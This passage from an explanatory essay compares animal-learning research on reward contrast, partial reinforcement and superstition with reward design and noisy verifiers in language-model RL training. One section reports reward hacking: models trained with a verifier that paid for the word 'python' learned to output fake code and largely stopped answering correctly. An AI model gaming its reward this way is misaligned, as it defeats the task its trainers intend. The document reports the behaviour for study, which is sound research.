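Reward size matters a great deal when a developer adds different rewards together. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a short answer earns a bonus, and the model samples one response of each kind:

| Response | Total with a bonus of 0.5 | GRPO advantage | Total with a bonus of 2 | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 1.5 | +1.34 | 3 | +1.34 |
| Right and long | 1 | +0.45 | 1 | −0.45 |
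| Wrong and short | 0.5 | −0.45 | 2 | +0.45 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.34 |

Raising the bonus from 0.5 to 2 reverses how training treats the two middle responses, so that it discourages the long right answer and encourages the short wrong one. Multiplying both rewards by ten would not change any advantage. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) avoids the reversal by keeping the weight of its length term below 0.5, which guarantees that any right answer outscores any wrong one. Within that limit, weights of 0.1 and 0.2 produced nearly identical training curves.

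Changing a reward's weight doesn't always have the intended effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit on a set of competition problems. The number of overlong answers clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. The researchers' explanation is that keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right.

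GRPO's scale invariance may also contribute. When all the answers to a hard problem are wrong, only the length reward separates them, and GRPO rescales that difference to the same size whatever the reward's weight. Scale invariance can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers' own method applies the weights after normalizing and was also insensitive to modest changes in them.

Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. A wrong answer could no longer earn anything by being short, which no adjustment of the weight could have achieved. Accuracy on the competition problems rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with the researchers' method. But the share of answers that ran over the limit also rose, from 2.1% to 29.2% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12.3% with the researchers' method.

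GRPO can also blur rewards that the designer wanted to keep distinct. If one of two responses scores 0 and the other meets one goal for a total of 1, the advantages are the same as if the other had met two goals for a total of 2. The method of Liu, Dong and colleagues normalizes each reward separately before adding them, so the response that meets both goals gets twice the advantage. (A further normalization across the whole batch then keeps the numbers in a stable range.)

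They compared the methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. The model followed the format 76% of the time after training with GRPO and 81% with the new method. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the model followed the format 0% of the time, although its accuracy was nearly as good as with the division. One plausible reason is that the division had been magnifying small format differences in groups whose answers were about equally correct.

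Rewards on very different scales cause a similar problem. If one reward varies by about 100 points within a group and another by 1, the first accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation, and dividing by that deviation leaves the second with almost no influence. *CorrGRPO* (2026) changes the denominator so that a reward with a large scale can't dominate it, but leaves the total in the numerator unchanged. *GrammarRL* (2026) puts two rewards on comparable scales before combining them. To do this, it measures each reward's typical spread on 100 held-out examples, and it repeats the measurement for each task and model size.

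### Testing a model for successive contrast

A direct test would train two identical copies of a model, one with a reward of 10 for each right answer and the other with a reward of 1. Once both reached the same success rate, the researcher would cut the first copy's reward to 1. If successive contrast occurred, the first copy would then do worse than the second on the same prompts and later catch up. Slower improvement alone wouldn't count, because Adam's lag would also cause it.

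The algorithm would have to skip dividing by the standard deviation, because otherwise the two copies would learn identically from identical responses. Some pairs would start the second phase with the optimizer and baseline reset, to separate the effects of their lag from anything stored in the weights. The researcher would also need many pairs, since noise could make one copy dip by chance. If the copies that had earned 10 still undershot consistently with both reset, none of the calculations above would explain it.

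No such test seems to have been published. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) comes closest, but it borrowed a different design from animal research. Pairs of identical copies of a small model played a text game in which they chose A or B twice. In each pair, one copy usually earned a reward for one particular sequence of choices, and the other received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. After 64 updates, Schulz reset the optimizer and trained both copies on a new task.

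The copy whose rewards had depended on its choices learned the new task faster in all eight pairs, improving by about 4 percentage points more on average. Copies that had received no rewards in the game learned about as fast as the twins, so most of the difference arose because having control helped, rather than because lacking it hurt. A model's reward history can therefore affect its later learning through the weights alone. Both copies in each of Schulz's pairs received rewards of the same size. Giving one copy larger rewards for the same choices would make this a version of Crespi's experiment.

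## Partial reinforcement: why animals persist longer after irregular rewards

Rats trained to run down an alley for food usually keep running longer after the food stops if they found it on only half of their runs than if they found it on every run. Psychologists call this the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*. Reward on every trial is *continuous reinforcement*, and reward on only some trials is *partial reinforcement*. The effect is puzzling if each reward strengthens the habit of running, because the rats rewarded on every run should then have the stronger habit and keep running longer.

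Lloyd Humphreys reported the effect in people in 1939. He taught students to blink at a light by following it with a puff of air to the eye. Some students got the puff on every trial and others on a random half. When the puffs stopped, the second group kept blinking at the light longer. Hull's theory of habit strength, which also had trouble explaining Crespi's results with rats, could not explain this. Capaldi (1994) recalls in *The sequential view* that Hull barely mentioned partial reinforcement in his 1943 book, except to admit that it might cause problems for his theory.

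### A change that is hard to notice

The simplest explanation, which Mowrer and Jones put forward in the 1940s, is that animals stop responding when they can tell that the rewards have stopped. For a rat that has always found food, the first empty goal box is new. For a rat that finds food on a random half of its runs, an empty box is normal, and the chance that five runs in a row will all be unrewarded is about 3%. If only a quarter of runs end in food, that chance rises to about 24%, so the end of reward is even harder to notice. Bacon trained rats with food on 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of trials, and the rats rewarded less often did persist longer.

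In *Perseveration of the partial reinforcement effect in extinction with rats*, Calef, Choban and colleagues trained ten rats with partial reinforcement and ten with continuous reinforcement. All of them then went through extinction three times, with a stage of continuous reinforcement before the second and third. The effect of the original training survived both of these stages. If the effect depended only on noticing that rewards had stopped, continuous reinforcement just before extinction should have removed it, because every rat would then have faced the same obvious change.

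Earlier training doesn't always make animals more persistent, though. Hulse moved one group of rats from random rewards to a regular pattern and finally to continuous reward. These rats gave up faster than rats that had received continuous reward throughout. Calef and colleagues found the opposite effect, but in both studies, rats with the same recent rewards behaved differently because of their earlier training.

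### Learning to run while frustrated

Frustration theory, which also explains why rats undershoot after a cut in reward, suggests why the effects of earlier training might last. According to Amsel's *Precis of Frustration Theory* (1994), a rat on partial reinforcement also learns to expect frustration in the alley, and this expectation at first interferes with running. But the rat keeps running and sometimes finds food, so the expectation of frustration eventually becomes one of the things that prompt it to run.

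When extinction begins and the food stops, a rat that was rewarded only some of the time has already learned to keep running while frustrated. A rat that always found food is now frustrated in the alley for the first time, and its training hasn't taught it to keep going.

*Resistance to Extinction*, a university textbook chapter, describes two experiments that support the idea that rats get frustrated when expected food is missing. Amsel and Roussel used an alley with two goal boxes in a row. The first held food half the time, and the second always held food. Rats ran faster to the second box after finding the first one empty. Daly found that rats would learn a new response just to get away from a place where food had stopped appearing.

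Amsel also cites evidence that persistence carries over between situations. In an experiment by Ross, rats had partial reinforcement while hungry. They then learned a different response while thirsty and received water every time. The earlier irregular rewards still made them more persistent when the water stopped. A reaction to frustration could carry over like this, but a rat's knowledge of how often a particular alley holds food should not.

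In Amsel's own data, rat pups show the partial reinforcement extinction effect at 12 to 14 days old, but they don't show negative contrast, the undershoot after a cut in reward, until 25 or 26 days. Amsel sees the two effects as different levels of a developing system, but the gap may also mean that very young pups persist for a simpler reason than frustration.

### Remembering the last failure

Capaldi's sequential theory explains this persistence by memory instead of frustration. At the start of each run, the rat remembers how its previous runs ended. If it finds food while remembering an unrewarded run, that memory becomes a cue to run. During extinction no run is rewarded, so a rat trained with partial reinforcement keeps having such memories and keeps running. A rat trained with continuous reinforcement has only learned to run while remembering a reward, and extinction soon removes that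 cue.

The number of failures in a row also matters in the theory. When food follows two failures, a rat learns to run while remembering two failures, which is more like extinction than remembering one. This explains why Tyler, Wortz and Bitterman found more persistence after an irregular 50% schedule than after strict alternation between food and no food. Alternation switches from failure to reward more often, but it never has two failures in a row. With little training, alternation produces more persistence than the irregular schedule. Capaldi's explanation is that a rat on the irregular schedule has not yet had enough practice with each number of consecutive failures.

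Rats seem to remember the result of their last trial. When rewarded and unrewarded trials alternate, they learn to run fast when food is due and slowly when it isn't, though the alley has no cue to which kind of trial it is. Capaldi and Spivey found this even with 24 hours between runs. Another laboratory failed to repeat the result, and Capaldi's explanation is that the memory was harder to retrieve because the start and goal boxes looked different.

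Capaldi, Hart and Stanley also showed how to remove the cue. Between an unrewarded run and a rewarded one, they placed rats directly in a goal box with food. When the rats next ran, they remembered this food rather than the unrewarded run, and they later gave up quickly. The food did not have this effect if it came in a box of a different brightness.

### Where the two theories disagree

Imagine two rats that make three runs a day and find food on one of them. With R for reward and N for no reward, the first rat's day is N-N-R and the second rat's is R-N-N. According to Capaldi, the first rat finds food while remembering two failures, so it learns to run after failures. The second rat's failures come at the end of the day. If its memory of them is weaker by morning, it learns less about running after failure and should give up sooner in extinction. (If it remembers them perfectly, the two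 schedules are the same repeating cycle.)

In Amsel's theory, anticipated frustration builds up over all the previous trials. Both rats should learn to run while anticipating it, so the order of rewards should matter much less.

In the closest test that Capaldi reports, one group of rats repeatedly got a small reward, nothing, then a large reward, while another got a large reward, nothing, then a small one. Both groups got the same total amount of food. Rats persisted longer when the large reward followed the unrewarded trial, as the sequential theory predicts. Capaldi argues that frustration theory cannot explain this result, but that depends on the version of the theory. Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, describe a version in which frustration itself lasts into the next trial, so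 the order of rewards would matter under that version too.

A sharper test by Capaldi and Waters used rats that had never found food in the alley. One group made five unrewarded runs and then five rewarded ones. Since these rats had no reason to expect food at first, the empty box could not have frustrated them. They still persisted longer than rats that had made five or ten runs, all rewarded.

Another experiment supports the frustration explanation. In *Extinction after Training with Runs Being Preceded by Nonrewarded Placements*, researchers put rats in an empty box just before each rewarded run, once a day for 20 days. One group sometimes found food in that box at other times, and the other never did. After five more rewarded runs, both groups made 40 runs without food, and the group that had reason to expect food in the box persisted longer. All the rats could remember an empty box when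 they found food in the alley, so memory of nonreward alone doesn't explain the difference.

Each theory therefore explains a result that the other explains poorly. Capaldi grants that frustration theory explains some things his own does not, such as why partially rewarded rats run faster than continuously rewarded ones at the start of the alley but slower near the goal.

### How the size of the reward matters

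After continuous reinforcement, rats used to large rewards give up sooner than rats used to small ones, but after partial reinforcement, larger rewards tend to make rats more persistent, as Wagner found in 1961. Amsel's theory explains both results by frustration. Losing a large reward is more frustrating, so a rat that has never learned to run while frustrated gives up sooner. On a partial schedule, the rat feels this stronger frustration during training, and the large reward teaches it to run anyway. Capaldi's theory explains the second result by memory: a larger reward makes the memory of failure a stronger cue to run.

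The pattern has limits. McCain (1970) reported in *Reward magnitude and instrumental responses* that the difference after continuous reinforcement becomes minimal or disappears after about 100 training trials, but considered the evidence on partial reinforcement less clear.

The position of large rewards in the training sequence also affects how long animals persist. Morris and Capaldi (1979), in *Extinction responding following partial reinforcement*, trained four groups of ten rats in a runway for 18 days. A small reward was one pellet and a large reward was 20. Every group had 27 unrewarded runs, but the groups differed in the size and number of the rewards that followed those runs.

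| Schedule on odd days | Schedule on even days | Rewarded runs in total | Second day of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-N-L | S-S-N-N-L | 45 | Little slowing |
| S-N-L-L-L | S-S-N-N-L-L-L | 81 | Marked slowing |
| S-N-S | S-S-N-N-S | 45 | Marked slowing |
| S-N-S-S-S | S-S-N-N-S-S-S | 81 | Marked slowing |

By the end of training, all four groups ran at about the same speed. They then made ten runs without food on each of two days. The groups hardly differed on the first day, but on the second only the rats that had received a single large reward after their failures kept up their speed. Two more large rewards each training day made rats significantly less persistent, while two more small ones made no significant difference.

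Morris and Capaldi's explanation is that large rewards raise the rat's expectations, so each failure falls further short of them and discourages running more. A large reward straight after a failure can make up for this by teaching the rat to run after failures, but a large reward after another reward only raises expectations. The experiment had no continuously rewarded group, so it compares partial schedules only with each other.

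### When regular rewards last longer

In most of these experiments, each animal had only one reward schedule. The results are harder to explain when the same animal has two. Amsel describes rats that always found food in a black alley but only sometimes in a white one. They became more persistent in both alleys than rats that always found food in both. This fits frustration theory, because anticipated frustration feels the same in either alley. Capaldi's theory would predict much the same result, based on the memory of failure instead.

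Other experiments found a difference between the two schedules. Rescorla (1999) used both schedules in the same session, each with its own signal, and his pigeons persisted longer with the partially rewarded signal. Seitz and colleagues note that later experiments with rats confirmed this. But Pavlik and his colleagues found that animals responded longest to the signal that had always brought a reward. Neither theory readily explains a difference in either direction.

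The effect can also reverse depending on the type of behaviour. When researchers give rats sugar water to drink and later take it away, rats that got it every time keep trying for longer than rats that got it only sometimes, and a richer solution makes them more persistent. Papini contrasts this with experiments in which a signal precedes food pellets, where rats persist longer after irregular rewards and give up sooner after larger ones.

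In John Nevin's theory of *behavioural momentum*, frequent reward makes behaviour harder to disrupt, much as greater mass makes a moving object harder to stop. The reversed result, in which animals persist longer after continuous reinforcement, should therefore be the normal one. Extinction partly counteracts this effect, because the end of reward is a bigger change for an animal that used to get a lot of it. Partial reinforcement thus weakens behaviour overall by providing fewer rewards, but it also makes the end of reward less noticeable, which slows the behaviour's decline.

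An experimenter who measures only extinction can miss the first effect, which may matter more outside the laboratory. Tree planters on a partial bonus scheme produced less than those on a full one, and partial schemes have lowered output even when they paid more on average.

Two experiments from 2013 measured both effects. In the first, 24 students chose between two buttons 200 times. One button always gave 8 points. The other averaged 9 points for the first 100 trials and then dropped to 1. Before the drop, it gave one group 9 points every time and the other group either 17 or 1, with equal probability. Both groups could therefore get the same reward on average, whereas in most earlier experiments partial reinforcement also meant less total reward.

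During training, students with the steady payoff chose the better button 92% of the time, compared with 68% for students with the irregular payoff. After the drop, they chose it 3% and 6% of the time, respectively. Irregular reward doubled persistence, but this was a gain of 3 percentage points, compared with a 24-point loss during training.

The researchers explained this with a model called *contingent sampling*. At each choice, a student looks at the last four outcomes, recalls earlier occasions that followed the same four, and picks the button that did better on those occasions. The screen showed what both buttons would have paid, so students kept learning about the one they hadn't chosen. After the drop, the last four outcomes are soon all bad. A student with the steady payoff had never seen four bad outcomes in a row before the drop, and the next one is bad too. A student with the irregular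 payoff has seen this about six times, since it should happen once in 16 trials, and some of those times a payoff of 17 came next, so a run of failures can become a reason to try again, as in Capaldi's theory.

The model also predicted when the benefits of irregular rewards would outweigh their drawbacks. In the second experiment, with 49 students, the steady alternative gave only 5 or 2 points. When it gave 5, irregular rewards reduced choices of the other button from 50% to 34% over the whole session. When it gave 2, they increased those choices from 51% to 58%. A competing model, in which people learn from a running average of payoffs, had predicted little difference between the schedules in either case.

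### A model with separate learning from reward and failure

Seitz and colleagues built a computational model for the case in which one animal has both schedules. In their model, each signal has two separate links to a response, one that encourages it and one that inhibits it. Both start at 0 and can rise to 1. If E is the encouraging link and I the inhibiting one, they change as follows:

after a rewarded response: E increases by 0.02 × (1 − E)

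after an unrewarded response: I increases by 0.0015 × (1 − I)

The tendency to respond is roughly E − I, with an adjustment for competing actions. Suppose training has brought E close to 1 for two signals, one rewarded every time and the other only sometimes. For the first signal, I is 0, and the first unrewarded response raises it by 0.0015. For the second, I might already be 0.4, so the next unrewarded response raises it by only 0.0009. Each failure during extinction has a smaller effect after partial reinforcement because the animal has already done some of the learning that extinction requires.

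The comparison needs care because Seitz and colleagues measure persistence as a proportion of responding on the first day of extinction. In the example, the response tendency starts at 1 for one signal and 0.6 for the other, and a single failure lowers each by 0.15%. If we ignore competing actions, the partially rewarded response declines more slowly mainly because the animal makes it less often and so meets fewer failures in each trial.

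The model makes the unusual prediction that the extra persistence should disappear if the animal can't respond on unrewarded trials, because no inhibition builds up. Seitz and colleagues tested this with pigeons that pecked a key on a screen. Food followed each of two signals on 25% of trials, but for one signal the key was missing on every trial without food. Only the other signal, which let the birds peck without reward, produced the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

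The discrimination account can also explain this. Because the key was missing on every unrewarded trial, the birds had never seen that signal and the key together without a chance of food, so the absence of food in extinction was easy to notice. The model also has a problem with long training. It predicts that a partially rewarded animal will eventually stop responding, even while the rewards continue, because inhibition keeps growing as long as some responses go unrewarded. Seitz and colleagues acknowledge that real animals don't do this.

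## Irregular and mistaken rewards in language model training

Irregular rewards tend to weaken an animal's behaviour while the rewards continue, but make it last longer once they stop. Language models get irregular rewards too, mostly by accident, because verifiers make mistakes. For example, a program that checks mathematics answers may look for "0.5" and reject "1/2". Researchers have studied in some detail how such mistakes affect what a model learns, but how long a habit lasts after its reward stops is a separate question that so far has to be worked out mostly from the training formulas.

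### How mistakes shrink the learning signal

A *false positive* is a reward for a wrong response, and a *false negative* is a missing reward for a right one. Suppose a verifier rewards 20% of wrong responses and fails to reward 30% of right ones, at random. A right response then earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap between them is 0.5, where a perfect verifier would give a gap of 1. In general, the gap is

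J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

Only the gap matters, because subtracting the baseline removes the reward that right and wrong responses have in common. If the model solves a problem half the time, the average reward with this verifier is 0.45. Right responses then have an average advantage of +0.25 and wrong ones −0.25, before any division by the standard deviation. A perfect verifier would give ±0.5, so this verifier's mistakes halve the signal without changing its direction. If J is 0, the rewards carry no information about which responses are right, and if J is negative, training favours the wrong ones.

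If right answers are rewarded only half the time, as in many animal experiments, and wrong answers never are, then J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is 0.5. GRPO makes an unrewarded right answer less likely if any other response in its group earns a reward, but on average the updates from rewarded right answers outweigh this effect.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a complication, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, include in their analysis. On a problem that the model solves half the time, the verifier in the example barely changes the standard deviation, so the signal is still about half. On a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, the mistakes raise the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.48, and the signal falls to less than a third. (Both figures assume large groups.)

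Real verifiers can be this unreliable. In measurements that Gupta and Joshi collect, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model checking answers to the same problems rejected 16.2% of the right ones and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones, so J was about 0.50. Such errors are rarely random and often depend on the format or wording of a response, so a model can learn to exploit or avoid them.

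### Training with deliberately unreliable rewards

Rad and colleagues tested their analysis by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They based the rewards on running each program against tests, then changed some of the rewards at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of 594 problems on the first attempt.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
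|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results follow J closely, but false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. This may be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, a false negative rate of 0.7 makes rewards rare and gives a standard deviation of about 0.19, while a false positive rate of 0.7 gives about 0.44. The gap in average reward between correct and incorrect answers is the same in both cases, so dividing it by the smaller number gives a signal 2.3 times as strong. By the same calculation, false positives give the stronger signal on a problem that the model nearly always solves.

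Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors slow learning but don't change the final success rate, as long as J is positive. Their experiment can't confirm this, because they stopped it after 1,410 updates, when the noisy runs were still behind. The conclusion also depends on leaving out the KL penalty, as they did. With the penalty, random errors lower the final success rate as well as slowing learning. In the earlier example, the frozen copy gives a right and a wrong answer equal chances, and β is 1. A perfect verifier raises the right answer's probability to about 73%, but a verifier with J = 0.5 raises it only to about 62%, the same as if the reward were halved.

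The closest equivalent of a 50% reward schedule is an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and withheld the reward from a random half of the right answers (false negatives). Afterwards, Qwen3-1.7B solved 84.1% of new problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a perfect verifier. OLMo3-7B lost much more, solving 80.0% instead of 93.5%. When the researchers instead rewarded a random half of the wrong answers (false positives), Qwen solved 82.2% and OLMo solved 87.4%. OLMo therefore suffered more from false negatives, as the formula predicts for a model that usually succeeds. Qwen suffered slightly more from false positives, which doesn't fit the formula.

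Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested noisier rewards on mathematics problems. They sampled four responses to each problem and swapped the rewards for right and wrong answers on a random 40% of problems, which reduced J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without the swaps. When they swapped the rewards on half the problems, making J zero, training failed.

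Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, was far less tolerant of wrong rewards, and its score fell to 0 when Lv and colleagues swapped the rewards on 30% of problems. Gupta and Joshi point out that J was still 0.4, so the formula predicts slower learning, not collapse. J describes only the average direction of the updates, and an individual run may collapse before the average takes effect. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also finds that a model tolerates noisy rewards better on tasks that already suit it.

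Lv and colleagues suggest that Qwen tolerates incorrect rewards because wrong answers often contain good reasoning, so rewarding them still encourages something useful. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.21% before its answers grew so long that many hit the length limit unfinished. Most of the improvement from 5% therefore seems to have come from drawing out abilities the model already had, which doesn't require accurate rewards. This makes the experiment weak evidence of how noise affects learning something new. The test may also overstate Qwen's ability, since *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had already seen MATH-500 problems. The problem extends beyond this experiment, because 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen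 model.

Lv and colleagues swapped rewards for whole problems because they expected errors on individual responses to do little harm. In an experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, however, individual errors did more harm than group errors. Swapping up to 15% of rewards a group at a time kept the best result within 2 points of a clean run, while swapping 10% of rewards individually lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

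Problems that the model always solves may be part of the reason. If all eight responses are right, flipping every reward gives eight zeros, and GRPO still makes no update. But if each reward has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, at least one of the eight rewards will be wrong 57% of the time. When exactly one is wrong, the correct response that received it gets an advantage of −2.65. These mistaken updates cancel out on average, but they make training noisier.

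### A keyword that pays half the time

The errors in these experiments were random, so a model's behavior could not make them more likely. Egashira and colleagues also studied errors that a model could learn to trigger. In one version, the verifier gave full reward to every right answer and to any response containing the word "python". Both models learned to write something that looked like Python code followed by an arbitrary number, and almost stopped giving right answers.

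In an appendix, the researchers rewarded the keyword only some of the time, while still always rewarding right answers. When the keyword was rewarded 80% of the time, it delayed learning considerably but no longer caused a complete collapse. Qwen's performance at first fell as before, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When the keyword was rewarded 50% of the time, the models didn't exploit it at all, and they learned almost as fast as with a perfect verifier.

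Comparing average rewards suggests why. The models initially solved about 20% of the problems, so a response containing "python" received more than the average reward even when the keyword was rewarded only half the time. Correct answers received even more. As they became common, the average reward passed 0.5, and GRPO began to discourage the keyword. When the keyword is rewarded 80% of the time, the average has to rise further before this happens, which fits Qwen's late recovery. When the keyword is always rewarded, a correct answer never receives a higher reward, and the keyword is much easier to produce.

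In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (2013), the value of the alternative also mattered when students chose between two buttons. The keyword experiment did not test persistence, however, because the rewards for the keyword never stopped.

### When every response scores zero

If a rat no longer finds food in an alley, it eventually stops running there. GRPO has no equivalent, because a group of identical scores produces no update. It makes no difference whether the earlier rewards were regular or irregular. Egashira and colleagues make a similar point about a verifier that rejects every answer in one subject area, where training gives the model nothing to learn from. (As with a reduced reward, a baseline that lags behind would not change this on average.)

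The habit may still change for other reasons. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the frozen copy, and in Rad and colleagues' analysis, a model trained with uninformative rewards and a penalty ends up with the copy's probabilities. The penalty acts throughout training, and the model moves back when the reward no longer holds it away from the copy. This looks like extinction, although the missing reward doesn't cause the pull. Training on other prompts can also alter the habit, because the model uses the same weights for all prompts.

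The usual explanations of persistence in animals hardly apply to language model training, because the model's input normally includes neither its scores nor its previous responses.

When a model works as an agent, however, its earlier failures can remain in its context, as when it runs a program, reads an error message and tries again. Rewarding it for eventual success could teach it to keep trying after a failure, much as Capaldi's rats learned to run after unrewarded trials. But even if the model learned to persist after failures it can see within a task, that wouldn't show that the habit would survive further training.

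### Rewarding something else instead

A habit declines under GRPO if an alternative earns more. For example, a model might have only two possible responses to a prompt, an old habit with probability p that now earns 0 and an alternative with probability 1 − p that earns 1. A single weight sets the log-odds of the habit, log(p / (1 − p)).

With no baseline, only the alternative produces an update. The model samples it with probability 1 − p, and the gradient of its log-probability is −p. The expected change is therefore

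change in log-odds of the habit = −α × p(1 − p)

where α is the step size. (A baseline would make the updates less noisy but leave this average the same.) If p is 0.9, then p(1 − p) is 0.09, and if p is 0.99, it is 0.0099. The weaker habit starts to reverse about nine times faster, because the model tries the alternative more often. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces the ratio to about three for very large groups. With groups of eight it is still about eight, since 92% of the groups for the stronger habit don't contain the alternative at all and so cause no update.

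In this simple model, a habit that was rewarded irregularly takes fewer updates to reverse than one that was rewarded every time over the same number of updates. Suppose two copies of the model start at p = 0.5 and α is 0.1. In the first copy, the habit always earns a reward of 1 and reaches 99% after about 1,080 updates. In the second, it earns that reward only half the time and reaches about 98% in the same number of updates. When the reward then moves to the alternative, the first copy needs another 1,080 updates to return to 50%, and the second needs only about 540.

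In this model, irregular reward makes a habit easier to undo, the opposite of the partial reinforcement extinction effect. This result is closer to Nevin's behavioural momentum, in which more frequent reward makes behaviour harder to disrupt. If training continues until both copies reach the same probability, the earlier schedule makes no difference, because their single weights are then identical. This is only a prediction of the simple model. A real language model has billions of weights, and two models that behave identically on a prompt may differ internally in ways that affect later training.

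No direct test of the partial reinforcement extinction effect in a language model seems to have been published. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes how a model's stated confidence recovers after a rare failure, and compares this recovery to behaviour on irregular reward schedules. But this is only an analogy, and the model may simply have been continuing the pattern of its earlier answers.

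Researchers could run a proper test by adapting a second experiment by Schulz. Like the first, it compares a copy whose rewards depend on its choices with one whose rewards don't, but Schulz prepared the answers in advance and gave both copies exactly two rewards in every eight games. Researchers could use this method to control how regularly a habit earns its reward, then start rewarding an alternative and measure how quickly each copy switches. Some pairs of copies should have equally strong habits when the alternative is introduced, because otherwise a difference in switching speed might reflect only the difference in habit strength.

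### Correcting a shortcut early or late

One experiment measured how the strength of an established habit affects later correction, though with regular rewards. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos. The model increasingly gave answers that didn't depend on the order of events. Xu measured this shortcut by shuffling the frames and counting how often the model's answer stayed the same. It did so 75% to 78% of the time early in training, rising to about 91%, with most of the increase between steps 16 and 24.

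Xu then added a penalty for right answers that stayed the same after shuffling. He trained the model with this penalty for 50 more steps from each of three points in the original run. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty began before the rise, ended at roughly 74% to 78% when it began during the rise, and stayed between 78% and 88% when it began after the shortcut was established. The early run started from a lower share, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because its share also fell further.

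We would expect this from the two-response model, since training has few alternatives to reward when a language model rarely answers in any other way. The match is only rough, because Xu's score is a count of questions, not the probability of a single response. The timing experiment also used only one model and one kind of penalty.

The penalty was also flawed because it could make a wrong answer worth more than a right one. A right answer in the correct format normally earned 1, but the penalty reduced this to 0 if the answer stayed the same after the shuffling, while a wrong answer in the correct format still earned 0.1. In a separate run with the same penalty from the start, the share of unchanged answers settled at 67%, but accuracy was only 61%, compared with 82% without the penalty. Xu attributes the lost accuracy mainly to the penalty removing lucky guesses, but the incentive to answer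 some questions wrongly could also have contributed.

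## Skinner's "superstitious" pigeons and the experiments that reinterpreted them

Rewards in animal experiments usually depend on what the animal does, even when they are irregular. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner removed that link. He kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, most famously every 15 seconds, regardless of what the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds still developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them.

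One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two birds swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and another made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these habits had been noticeable before the feedings began.

Skinner called this "a sort of superstition" and compared it to the rituals of card players who want to change their luck. Psychologists still use the term *superstitious behaviour* for regular behaviour that appears when rewards arrive regardless of what the animal does. The term implies no particular cause, so it still applies even though later researchers rejected much of Skinner's explanation.

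### The chance-pairing loop

Skinner thought the process was obvious. A bird might happen to be turning when the food hopper appears. The food reinforces turning, even though turning didn't cause it to arrive, so the bird turns more. It is then more likely to be turning when the next food arrives, which reinforces turning again.

Suppose a bird divides its time equally among ten activities, so each has a 10% chance of coinciding with the food. If food arrives while the bird is turning, and this raises turning to 20% of its time, the other nine activities fall to about 9% each. Turning is then more than twice as likely as any other activity to coincide with the next feeding. Which activity becomes more frequent depends on chance, so different birds should develop different habits.

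The loop can also fail, because every turn that brings no food weakens the habit. Skinner therefore expected short intervals between feedings to work best. A pigeon's behavior also varies less two seconds after a feeding than ten seconds after, so a quick second feeding is more likely to reinforce the same response. He found 15 seconds very effective and one minute much less so, although he could lengthen the interval to two minutes for one bird that already had a habit.

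Skinner's most striking result came from a bird that he fed once a minute. The bird first made a sharp movement of its head to the left, which over many hours grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. Most of its earlier hops had not coincided with food, so this persistence resembles the partial reinforcement extinction effect. The hopping returned when Skinner resumed the free food. But after he extinguished it a second time, free food produced a walking habit instead, as might happen if the habit that forms depends on chance.

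Skinner conceded that his feeding schedule was not quite neutral, since feeding a pigeon every 15 seconds in effect rewards whatever pigeons tend to do 15 seconds after eating. His argument that the habits arose by chance therefore relied heavily on how much they differed between birds, which he recorded only casually. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that Skinner reported neither the number of sessions nor the timing of each habit relative to the food.

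### A second-by-second record

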